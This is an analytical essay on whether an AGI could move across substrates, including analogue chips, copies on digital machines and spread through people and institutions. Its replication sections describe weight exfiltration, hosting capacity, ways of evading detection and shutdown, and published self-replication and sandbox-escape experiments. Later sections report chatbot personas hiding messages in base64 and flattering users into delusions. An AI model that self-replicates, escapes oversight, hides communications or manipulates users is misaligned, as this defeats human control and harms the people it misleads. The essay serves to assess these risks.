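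Its weakness is that behaviour reveals only part of what a system contains. If the example model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token it writes carries at most about 17 bits, so it would have to write at least 240 billion tokens to convey as much information as its parameters hold. A student can learn to imitate well from much less text, since parameters contain a lot of redundancy and it can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. But training can't pass on a memory or a rarely used skill that never affects the answers used in training.

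Even a student that gave all the same answers as the AGI would raise a problem for Bach's claim. The view behind substrate independence is that an intelligence is the computation it carries out. If the student reaches those answers by different steps, it carries out a different computation, so it may be better described as a successor to the AGI than as the AGI itself.

### Knowledge tied to one device

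For some hardware, teaching may be the only option. In a common type of analogue chip, the parameters are the conductances of tiny devices (how easily each lets current through). The current through a device is the voltage multiplied by its conductance, so each device multiplies, and joining the wires adds the results. This saves energy because the parameters never have to move, but no two devices are quite alike.

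Suppose that a connection in a trained network should have a strength of 1.00. On the first chip, the device delivers 5% more than its setting, so training produces a setting of about 0.95. If we copy that setting to a second chip, where the corresponding device delivers 5% less, the strength is about 0.90. Errors like this across billions of connections could ruin the network. This is the problem behind Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation. Hinton wrote in 2022 that the learned parameters "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in Kleiner). Another chip would have to learn the same knowledge afresh, with the first chip as its teacher if that chip still works.

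Kleiner considers two readings of Hinton possible. On the more modest reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary one that no outside programmer knows in full, so an AGI could escape by measuring its own hardware. Anyone who knew both 5% errors could set the second device to 1.05 and get the right strength, although doing this for a trillion devices would be a huge job, and many errors are more complicated than a fixed percentage. On the stronger reading, the computation uses physical properties that no Turing machine has, and measurement might not be enough.

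Today's AI models are ordinary digital programs, so they can be copied from one suitable computer to another. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues, largely from the example of natural minds, that AGI may need mortal computation, in which the program is inseparable from the hardware it runs on. If that is right, an AGI would be much harder to move than today's models.

Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, take a middle course between copying and teaching. They leave a model's original parameters fixed on the analogue chip and train a small set of additional ones, which both learn the new task and compensate for the hardware's errors. The method improved results under noisy conditions for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It is unclear how well it would work for the example model, which is 125 times the size of the larger one.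 *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that the earlier analogue studies it reviews used language models of only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

### Models that have moved between chips

DeBole and colleagues moved a language model with 8 billion parameters from GPUs to NorthPole, an experimental IBM chip that keeps model parameters entirely in its own memory. Each chip has only 192 MB for parameters and intermediate results, so the team spread the model over 84 single-chip cards, using two for each of its 40 layers and four for the output.

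The original model used 16-bit numbers. To save space, the team rounded its parameters to 4 bits, then trained the rounded model for up to two weeks on eight GPUs to recover the lost accuracy. The rounded model averaged 56.8 on 19 tests, compared with 56.4 for the original. It produced a token every 2.8 milliseconds for each user, and the installation drew 10 kilowatts. The team says a model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards. At the same ratio, the example model would need about 3,700 cards, which would fill 13 of IBM's racks.

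The same kind of rounding helps fit models onto phones. It shrinks a model with 8 billion parameters from 16 GB to 4 GB, which a good phone can hold. The example model is already rounded to 4 bits per parameter and still takes 500 GB. A phone with 8 GB free has room for less than 2% of it, so the model would have to train a student with about 16 billion parameters that could run there.

Neuromorphic chips are less like GPUs. They have many small cores that exchange signals somewhat as neurons do. For Intel's Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues chose a 370-million-parameter language model that, unlike most, avoids large matrix multiplications. The chip uses whole-number arithmetic, so they replaced one function with a table of precomputed values and approximated another. They also raised a constant from one millionth to one thousandth because the original was too small for the chip's number format.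 In tests on a GPU, the adapted model's score fell by 10.7% with 8-bit intermediate results but did not fall with 16-bit ones.

The team estimates that the model would produce 41.5 tokens a second on Loihi 2. Conventional models of similar size produced about 13 to 15 on a small NVIDIA computer and used roughly two to three times as much energy per token. The Loihi figures come from a preliminary version, for which the team had implemented a single block of the model on one chip. The experiment also started with a model that suited the chip. A conventional model would have to be converted into a different kind of network to gain the same advantages, probably by distillation.

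### AI systems that write code for new chips

People did the work in these cases, but AI systems have begun to take over one of the hardest parts, rewriting kernels for different chips. Kernels are short programs that carry out basic operations such as multiplying matrices, and a model's speed depends on them. A kernel written for one chip usually runs badly on another or not at all, because chips arrange memory and divide up work differently. *KForge* (2026) notes that converting kernels is "rarely a syntactic translation" and describes an AI system that writes them for chips from four manufacturers.

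*KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, reports that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip. If even one kernel is missing, part of the model may have to run on other hardware. In one case, Meta had to use separate computers to prepare the data, which raised the delay for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Meta's AI system writes a kernel, tests it, measures its speed and tries again. It produced correct kernels for 160 operations on each of three types of chip, and Meta says the system cut the work from weeks to hours.

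One of the three was Meta's own chip, which the underlying language models had not learned about in training, so the team gave the system documents about it. Such help seems to matter a great deal. In *NKI-Agent*, Tang, Huan and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.8, an advanced Anthropic model, on kernels for an Amazon chip with no public training data, and it scored 6% with one attempt and no tools. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system for its own chips, which also relies on testing and measurement and can work with a human engineer or alone. Most of these results come from the companies that built the systems, and the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) says that further progress will depend on more reliable evaluation.

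An AGI could probably do at least as well with its own kernels. It could then move to an unfamiliar chip without waiting for human engineers, as long as it had access to the chip and its documentation. It wouldn't need to understand itself deeply, since a kernel can multiply matrices correctly whatever the numbers in them mean.

But all of these moves were between chips that engineers had designed to run other people's programs. Such chips come with an instruction set, manuals and tools that report mistakes. A forest has none of these, so an AGI would first have to find out which operations the forest could perform. A test on a chip often takes seconds, but in a forest the AGI might have to wait for something to grow before it could see the result. If each test took a day, a thousand tests would take almost three years.

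## Spreading through digital computers

An AGI that is an ordinary digital program already meets two of the seven conditions for spreading to other digital computers. It can run on more than one kind of chip, and it can copy its own files without understanding how they make it intelligent. Digital copies are also exact. A computer can check a copy by calculating a short number, called a checksum, from each file. If the checksums match, the files are almost certainly identical. Bach's claim is therefore strongest for digital computers. The main uncertainties are how many machines could run the AGI and whether it could get onto them and stay there.

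### Making a copy

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica needs the model's weights (its parameters), the application code that lets it act as an agent, and the software that both run on. The agent would also have to copy any notes it had kept, or the replica would have no record of what the original had done since its training.

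The agent must first obtain its weights, and a running model can't normally read its own. The chips use the weights to calculate each token, but the model outputs only text, and the program that carries out its commands usually runs on another computer with no access to the weights file. Open-weight models are an exception because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A closed model's weights stay on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls.

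Moving the weights is easy by comparison. The example model's 500 GB is 4 trillion bits, which takes about 11 hours to send at 100 megabits a second, or about 1.1 hours at 1 gigabit a second. A developer can make the first move much slower by limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold the weights. Suppose one server writes 10,000 tokens a second for all its users, which is about 40 kilobytes of text at 4 bytes per token. If outgoing data were limited to that rate, the weights would take about 145 days to send. This protection is weaker for a developer with thousands of servers, because their combined text output is far larger.

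The copy then needs a machine that can hold it, and someone has to pay for the machine's time unless the AGI uses it without permission. At an assumed $2 an hour per AI chip, renting eight chips for a year costs about $140,000. A system that could do the full range of intellectual work might well earn that much, provided it could find clients and open an account. Finally, the copy has to stay on the machine even though owners wipe computers, replace them and change their passwords, often for reasons unrelated to AI.

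### Where the example model would fit

To run at full speed, the example model needs all its parameters in working memory. Two widely used Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100, come in versions with 80 GB of memory. Seven of these chips would barely hold the model. Servers commonly contain eight, which leaves some room for the text the model is processing.

| Machine | Working memory | Share of the example model it could hold |
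|---|---|---|
| Average smartphone, 2026 | 8.5 GB | 1.7% |
| Gaming PC with the most common amount of memory | 32 GB | 6.4% |
| One A100 or H100 | 80 GB | 16% |
| Server with eight of these chips | 640 GB | All of it, with 140 GB to spare |

The smartphone figure is a projection by the market research firm TrendForce, in *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). It is 10% higher than a year earlier, and at that rate the average phone would reach 500 GB in about 43 years. The PC figure comes from a survey of users' computers by the online games store Steam (2026). In September 2026, only 0.53% of the surveyed computers had more than 64 GB of memory.

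We estimate that about one in 800 of the world's AI machines and Windows PCs could host the whole model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. If every eight H100-equivalents could host one copy, and all these chips dropped their present work, there would be room for about 2 million copies. Microsoft counts 1.6 billion PCs that use Windows each month (Windows Latest, 2026), and we assume that none of them has enough memory to host the model. If each group of eight chips counts as one machine, the groups make up about 0.12% of all these machines.

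The estimate is rough because an H100-equivalent measures speed, and chips with the same speed can have different amounts of memory. The count also leaves out servers without AI chips, some of which have more than 500 GB of memory and could run the model, though more slowly. If there were 10 million such servers, which is a guess, the share would rise to about 0.7%. Including the world's phones would lower it again, since there are billions of them and none could hold the model.

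Far more machines could store the model. About 41% of the computers in Steam's survey have at least 500 GB of free disk space. They could also run the model, slowly, by reading parameters from the disk as needed. A fast disk delivers perhaps 5 GB a second and each token uses 25 GB of parameters, so a token would take 5 seconds and a 500-token answer about 42 minutes. Reading the parameters from disk is a thousand times slower than reading them from an AI chip's memory.

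A few companies own most of the suitable hardware. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about a quarter of the total and Chinese companies together have just over 5%. The number of sites these chips occupy is less clear, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track location and its separate list of large data centres covers less than half of the world's stock.

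The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading AI developers used at the end of 2025. The estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the chips in operation. The rest did other work, such as choosing advertisements and serving the cloud companies' other customers.

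### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models for the separate skills that replication requires. The 20 evaluations in its RepliBench benchmark cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In one task, the model has to pass financial services' identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing time from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

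The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. The tasks were simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would get through all four only 13% of the time. The institute judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

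Scores like these also depend on how many attempts the testers allow. In the original RepliBench study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts at a task would pass it about half the time. This scoring is too generous if the first failure sets off an alarm, though it is fair if failures go unnoticed.

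The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) said that models would have to combine several capabilities over long periods to escape human control, which current systems could not do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared RepliBench with another 2025 study, in which a model often copied itself after the researchers had given it access to the target machine. The review found that neither showed a model replicating for long without human help and against realistic obstacles, and called the remaining gap substantial.

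A newer experiment closes part of that gap. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable test machine, copy a model onto it and start it up. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs (33%), and a model with 122 billion parameters did so in 9 of 47 (19%). These figures exclude runs in which the model refused.

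The team also tested closed models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. Neither had access to its own weights, so they installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The 81% success rate shows that an AI can often take over a machine and set up a model there, but an AGI that did the same would have spread a different model rather than itself.

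In a further trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human help, and the team then ended the experiment. Current models can therefore carry out the whole sequence, but each target machine had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences. The team had also supplied machines with suitable AI chips, so the agents didn't have to find scarce hardware, pay for it or hide from its owner.

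An AGI with a low success rate could still spread, because the original keeps running after a failed attempt. Like an infectious disease, it would spread if each copy produced more than one new copy, on average, before somebody switched it off. The 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 6% of runs at the third machine in a chain. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor, whereas at 33% it would need three. If each copy made one attempt a day, owners who shut down every copy after two weeks would stop the spread at the 6% rate but not at 33%.

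Growth could be fast while it lasted. If every copy of the example model made another copy each day, one copy would become about 2 million after three weeks, enough to fill all the AI chips running at the end of 2025.

### Acting on a machine and running on it

An AI agent can control a computer without running on it. When an agent edits files on someone's laptop, the model usually runs in a data centre and sends short commands to the laptop, which carries them out and sends back the results. A command might be 500 bytes long, a billionth of the size of the example model's weights. An AGI could therefore act on almost any computer it could connect to, including the vast majority that could never hold it.

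In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. Air and colleagues point out that the model's weights did not move and no copy was made, so the escape is evidence of how far an AI's actions can reach, not of an AI spreading to new machines.

The difference matters most when someone tries to stop the AI. If the data centre shuts the model down, the agent on the laptop stops too. It may have left behind a small program that keeps running, but that program is a tool the AGI made and has none of the AGI's intelligence.

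### Detection and shutdown

A copy of the example model would use about 10 kilowatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s need more than 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each, and Epoch AI says a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. About eight average American homes together use 10 kilowatts, so a copy would be conspicuous in a house or a small office. In a 100-megawatt data centre, it would use one ten-thousandth of the total, and the owner would be more likely to find it by checking which customer was using which chips than by monitoring power. A million copies would need 10 gigawatts, which is too much to go unnoticed.

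Large files attract attention too. The blogger silverjaanus, in *Would we know if AGI is already born?*, recalls that Google's Chrome browser once downloaded a 4 GB model without telling its users, and that people found it and published what they had found. The example model is 125 times larger. An AGI could try to avoid large downloads by spreading one copy thinly over many ordinary devices, but the blogger expects that their owners would notice them getting hot and slow. (It would also have to wait for data to travel between the devices, a separate problem.)

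Chips with a lot of memory are expensive, and most already have paying users, so their owners have a commercial reason to check why one is busy. These chips may become less scarce, since the industry is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025.

Owners can also switch machines off. Concentrated ownership makes this easier, because five companies could search 71% of the world's AI computing power. The other 29% could still hold about 580,000 copies of the example model, and Chinese companies' share alone could hold about 100,000. Many owners in several countries would therefore have to cooperate in a complete shutdown, and if they missed one copy, it could start spreading again.

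*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that once a dangerous system exists, controls on training matter less, and governments would have to restrict the running of trained models. If that failed, the remaining options would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools for use against the rogue system.

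### Smaller models and rented chips

All these limits are weaker for a smaller model. At 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model is 13.5 GB and would take 18 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. About 37% of the computers in Steam's survey have a graphics card with at least 16 GB of memory, enough to hold the model and a modest amount of text. Running the model on such a card would use about as much power as a demanding video game.

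Small models are also becoming more capable. In the replication experiment, Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, a leading closed model that OpenAI released in March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by only four to eight months. silverjaanus mentions a calculation that developers could shrink a model up to a hundredfold, which would reduce the example model to 5 GB, but gives no source.

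Replicating on an easy test machine is a narrow task, and nobody has shown that 27 billion parameters are enough for the full range of intellectual work, so it doesn't follow that an AGI could run on a gaming PC. An AGI could train a smaller model to act on its behalf, but the AGI itself could still run only on machines with enough capacity for it.

Renting weakens the limits differently, because a cloud company expects its customers to use a lot of power and move large files. A copy that paid its bills would look much like any other customer, and the company would have no commercial reason to switch it off. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI. The AGI would still have to pass identity checks and leave payment records, and the provider could close its account if it learned who the customer was. A human accomplice or a company acting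 for the AGI could help with the checks, though anyone who helped might report it.

An AGI would spread most easily if people wanted it to. Cloud companies already install models from several developers in their data centres because customers pay to use them. With the owners' consent, an AGI would not need to steal its weights, break into anything or hide, and the main limit would be the number of chips. Google's chips alone, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, could hold some 625,000 copies of the example model, though Google could also switch all of them off.

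## Spreading through ideas, people and institutions

The companies that own most of these chips process information too. Google takes in facts about prices, customers and rivals, and its employees turn them into decisions by following rules and passing on messages. Ideas also change as they pass between people. If an AGI could extend itself into anything that computes, it ought to be able to spread through culture and institutions as well as data centres.

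### Memes

Richard Dawkins, a British evolutionary biologist, coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that natural selection can work on anything that is copied with occasional differences, provided that some versions are copied more than others. Genes meet these conditions, and he thought that tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots do too, because people imitate them. A meme can spread without being true or useful, as when people pass on a chain letter because it falsely promises them luck.

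One objection is that memes have no clear boundaries. Dawkins asked whether a symphony is one meme or many. He answered that a phrase from it counts as a meme if it is memorable enough for people to copy separately, as when a radio station uses it as a call sign. The unit therefore depends on what people copy, which makes memes hard to count.

A different problem, raised by the anthropologist Dan Sperber, is that people seldom copy ideas faithfully. Someone who retells Little Red Riding Hood rebuilds the story from its gist and from what they already know about stories. Tellings may stay alike because human minds are alike, even with little exact copying. Dawkins replied that learners often copy the instructions instead of the result. A child who learns to fold a paper boat from a sloppy example will usually make the intended fold.

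Sperber's objection matters more for an AGI. Culture preserves a gist or a short list of instructions well, but an AGI that is a digital program consists of a vast number of exact values, with no gist a person could learn.

### Institutions as agents

Bach thinks that institutions can be agents in their own right. In his February 2023 interview with Jim Rutt, he said that a corporation such as Intel is sentient, by which he meant that it understands what it is and what it is doing, not that it can feel, which is the usual meaning of the word. Intel has a legal model of itself and models of its actions, values and direction. People do most of the thinking this takes, but in roles they have to submit to. Bach added that other information-processing systems could fill the same roles if their models were coherent enough. He doubts that Intel is conscious, because it doesn't keep track of its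 own attention from moment to moment.

He similarly described a god as a software agent that believers run together by deciding to serve it. He read three of Thomas Aquinas's virtues as rules for building such an agent. Faith is the willingness to submit to the larger agent's project, love is finding and working with others who serve it, and hope is investing in it before it can give anything back. Such a god can get a cathedral built even if it exists only in its followers' actions.

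If Bach is right, agents already run on groups of people. But these agents developed there and consist of things people do well, such as keeping to a role or acting on a shared story. An AGI built for chips is a very different program, so it might not run on people. Bach's remark about filling roles also suggests that the institution would spread, rather than the AGI. If AI systems took over most of the jobs at Intel, the company would have moved to a new substrate, while the AI systems would still be running on chips.

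### Eight billion people as a computer

In 1978, the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a nation acting out a mind. In his scenario, the government of China persuades its people, then about a billion, to take part for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio and a simple instruction about which signal to send in response to which, and together they control an artificial body. Block meant this as an objection to functionalism, because the nation would have the causal organisation that functionalists consider sufficient for a mind, yet he found it hard to believe that it would feel anything. Some functionalists accept that it would.

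Such a nation would think slowly, whether or not it felt anything. The example model needs 100 billion operations per token, so 8 billion people each doing one operation a second, with no delay in communication, would take 12.5 seconds to produce a token and about an hour and three quarters to produce a 500-token answer. A single high-end AI chip does 125,000 times as many operations a second as all of those people would together.

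The estimate leaves out a good deal:

- Few people can multiply two numbers every second, and babies can't do it at all. At ten seconds per operation, a token would take about two minutes.
- Results have to reach the people who need them next. The model works through its layers in order, so if it had 100 layers and messages took ten seconds at each one, communication alone would add about 17 minutes per token.
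- The work might not divide evenly. Each person would look after 125 of the trillion parameters, but a token uses only one parameter in 20. If the same 400 million people held all the ones in use, they would need over four minutes while everybody else waited.
- People make mistakes. One wrong answer in a thousand would mean 100 million errors per token, and having three people do each sum as a check would triple the work.
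- People sleep, and they would have to agree to take part.

Real institutions are much smaller. On the same generous assumptions, a company with 100,000 employees would need 11.6 days to produce each token and almost 16 years to finish the answer.

This would also waste the employees' abilities, because they can do much harder things than multiply. A company of that size can design a processor or run an airline, but it does so with its employees' own thinking. If an AGI gave the company a goal and the employees worked out how to reach it, the company would be carrying out their computation, not the AGI's.

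### What people could remember

Storing a model is less demanding than running it. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) found that speech in 17 languages conveys about 39 bits a second on average. At that rate, one person would need about 3,250 years to read the example model's 4 trillion bits aloud, and a million people, each reading a different part, would need about 28 and a half hours. These estimates are optimistic because the rate comes from ordinary speech, while the weights are a list of numbers. At three numbers a second, one reader would take over 10,000 years.

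The listeners would forget almost all of it. Divided among 8 billion people, the weights come to 500 bits per person, or roughly 15 ten-digit phone numbers. Many people could learn that much with effort, but they would have to remember it exactly for years, and part of the model would be lost whenever somebody died unless others had learned the same numbers. Paper would work better, since at one printed character per parameter the weights would fill about 1.1 million books of 300 pages, which a large library could hold.

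People can easily remember and pass on something much shorter, such as a description of an AGI, a goal it had, or a prompt that makes a language model behave in a certain way. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) point out that AI agents carry system prompts (standing instructions), memory files and configurations that they could hand on to descendants, with edits to those files acting as mutations. The files can be so short because the descendants start from the same pretrained model. A prompt of 3,000 characters holds less than a hundred-millionth as many bits as the example model's weights, and the rest of the information has to be on the machine that runs it. On a different model, the same prompt may produce a rather different personality.

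### Persuasion

To influence people, an AI needs only a way to communicate with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far between AI and skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI and human experts tried to persuade 6,923 people recruited online.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, instructed to rely on information.

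| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned to spend eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by one point, which could have been chance.

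The AI seems to have won by writing more. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, three times as many as the restricted one. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

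A fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. All the participants had chosen to join a paid study, and each was talking to a stranger. Friends or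 doctors might do better against an AI than the debaters did, and people outside a study may not spend 14 minutes with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds.

Influencing people takes far less computing than running an AGI on them. At the rate in these experiments, a conversation needs about 2,500 tokens from the AI. In about 23 days, a thousand servers writing 10,000 tokens a second each could produce enough text for one conversation with every person on Earth, though getting people to read it would be harder.

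### Personas that users passed on

In 2025, some people began spreading text that chatbots had written about themselves. Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, described this in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a typical case, someone had long conversations with ChatGPT, usually GPT-4o, and came to believe that a conscious being had woken up in it. This persona (a character that the model plays) wrote at length about spirals, recursion and its own awareness. The user posted its manifestos on Reddit and often campaigned for AI rights.

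Users also shared two kinds of text that Lopez calls seeds and spores. Seeds are short prompts for bringing out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. Spores are longer records of one persona, which let it continue in a new chat or on another company's model.

Lopez regards the persona as the agent and the language model as its substrate. On that view, a spore stores an agent in human culture, and the agent moves to a new substrate when someone pastes the spore into a different chatbot. The computation still happens in a data centre. Some users also carried messages between two personas by copying and pasting. In one such exchange, the personas switched to base64, a text encoding that people can't read at a glance, so the users probably no longer knew what they were passing on.

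The evidence for all this is thin. Lopez searched hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, without a systematic count or a comparison group, so the claim that drug users and people with mental illness were more susceptible is only an impression. Lopez later estimated that there were about 10,000 cases in 2025, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian summary of an article in The Verge. That would be about one in 19,000 daily ChatGPT users, based on the figure of 190 million in Lopez's post. The Czech site SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi* reports that many of the accounts got almost no response and in effect had one reader.

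It is also unclear how far the personas spread at all, rather than appearing separately in many conversations. The seeds are some evidence of spreading, but Lopez concluded that the main themes had usually arisen independently, after noticing that users were upset to find other people posting what they took to be their own discoveries. SMARTmania adds that almost any model can get into a similar state, including a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, before the wave began. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes texts that researchers evolved to spread from one language model to another. Whatever their message, many came to mention resonance, the model as a carrier of memory, and a great coming unity. Language models may drift towards this sort of writing on their own, although recent ones could also have learned it from the posts of 2025. Sperber's objection to memes applies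 here too, since the personas may be similar because the models are.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later LessWrong post, predicts, among other things, that the personas should diversify if they evolve as parasites do. If they still looked the same in late 2026 and still attracted the same kinds of people, this would count against strong natural selection. In the comments, one reader argued that companies' training methods shape the personas and that selection among copies has little effect. Another said that new cases seemed to have largely stopped once OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A moderator of a Reddit forum about AI risk thought such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, but nobody in the discussion had proper statistics.

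A commenter on Lopez's original post objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that people who think they have found a conscious being in distress will naturally try to help it. The commenter considered this misguided altruism, which hosts don't usually show towards parasites. Lopez answered that willing help doesn't rule out parasitism, because an ant infected with cordyceps might feel happy too. The psychiatrist Joe Pierre, quoted in Dagens PS's *Spiralism*, prefers a simpler explanation, that people readily attribute human qualities to a computer that talks like a person, and user and chatbot then take the conversation further and further from reality.

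There is better evidence that a chatbot can lead an individual user astray. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on the conversations themselves. One user, who thought the chatbot was sentient, showed it articles and accounts from people they knew that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that flattery can mislead even someone who weighs evidence perfectly. The effect becomes weaker but doesn't disappear if the chatbot may state only facts and the user knows that it tends to flatter. (A chatbot can still choose which facts to mention.)

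### A model of memes in people and machines

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, think that language models have changed how memes evolve. For most of history, memes could last only in human minds and institutions, which limited them to things that people could remember and cared about. Language models can now recombine and repeat them cheaply and quickly. To describe this, the team proposes a version of the replicator-mutator equation, which biologists use for populations that reproduce with errors:

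dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ Σⱼ Mⱼᵢ

Here xᵢ is the share of meme i in everything that people and language models write, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The meme's fitness, fᵢ, is how readily it spreads, and f̄ is the average fitness of all memes, weighted by their shares. In the first term, a meme's share grows if it spreads better than average and shrinks if it spreads worse. Mᵢⱼ is the rate at which meme j turns into meme i, so the second term adds up what meme i gains when other memes change into it. The last term is what it loses by changing into others.

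Suppose there are only two memes. Meme 1 has a fitness of 1 and a 90% share, and meme 2 has a fitness of 2 and a 10% share. The average fitness is 1.1, so the first term for meme 2 is 0.1 × (2 − 1.1) = 0.09. If people garble meme 2 into meme 1 at a rate of 0.05 and never do the reverse, meme 2 loses 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Its share grows at 0.085 per unit of time and eventually settles at 95%. But if the garbling rate were more than 1, which is meme 2's advantage in fitness, meme 2 would die out even though it spreads twice as readily. This is a precise form of the objection about unfaithful copying. Copying and pasting keeps the garbling rate close to zero, which gives a seed prompt an advantage over a folk tale.

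A second equation describes memory:

dEᵢ/dt = α(Nxᵢ − Eᵢ)

Exposure, Eᵢ, is how much of meme i an average person or language model has absorbed. N is the total amount of writing produced per unit of time, so Nxᵢ is the current supply of the meme. Exposure moves towards that supply at a speed set by α. Solé and colleagues give people a higher α than language models because people attend more to recent things, while models retain old text. With made-up values of 1 per month for people and 0.05 for models, six months after a meme vanished from circulation, exposure to it would have fallen to 0.25% of its former level among people but only to 74% among models. A chatbot could bring back an idea that people had forgotten.

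Exposure feeds back into the first equation through the mutation rates. The team calculates each rate, Mᵢⱼ, by adding a term for people to a term for language models. Each term is the product of the similarity in meaning between memes i and j, exposure to j, and how strongly that kind of writer influences the whole. New variants therefore tend to resemble what people and models have already been exposed to.

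The team offers this as a framework and hasn't fitted it to data. Using it would require listing the separate memes and measuring each one's fitness, which raises the old problem of deciding what counts as one meme. The equations also track only how common each piece of text is, so a slogan invented by an AGI could reach a share of 100% without any of the AGI's computation taking place in the people who repeated it.

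### What influence alone could do

This evidence concerns influence and doesn't show an AI running in a population or an institution, but influence could be dangerous even without that.

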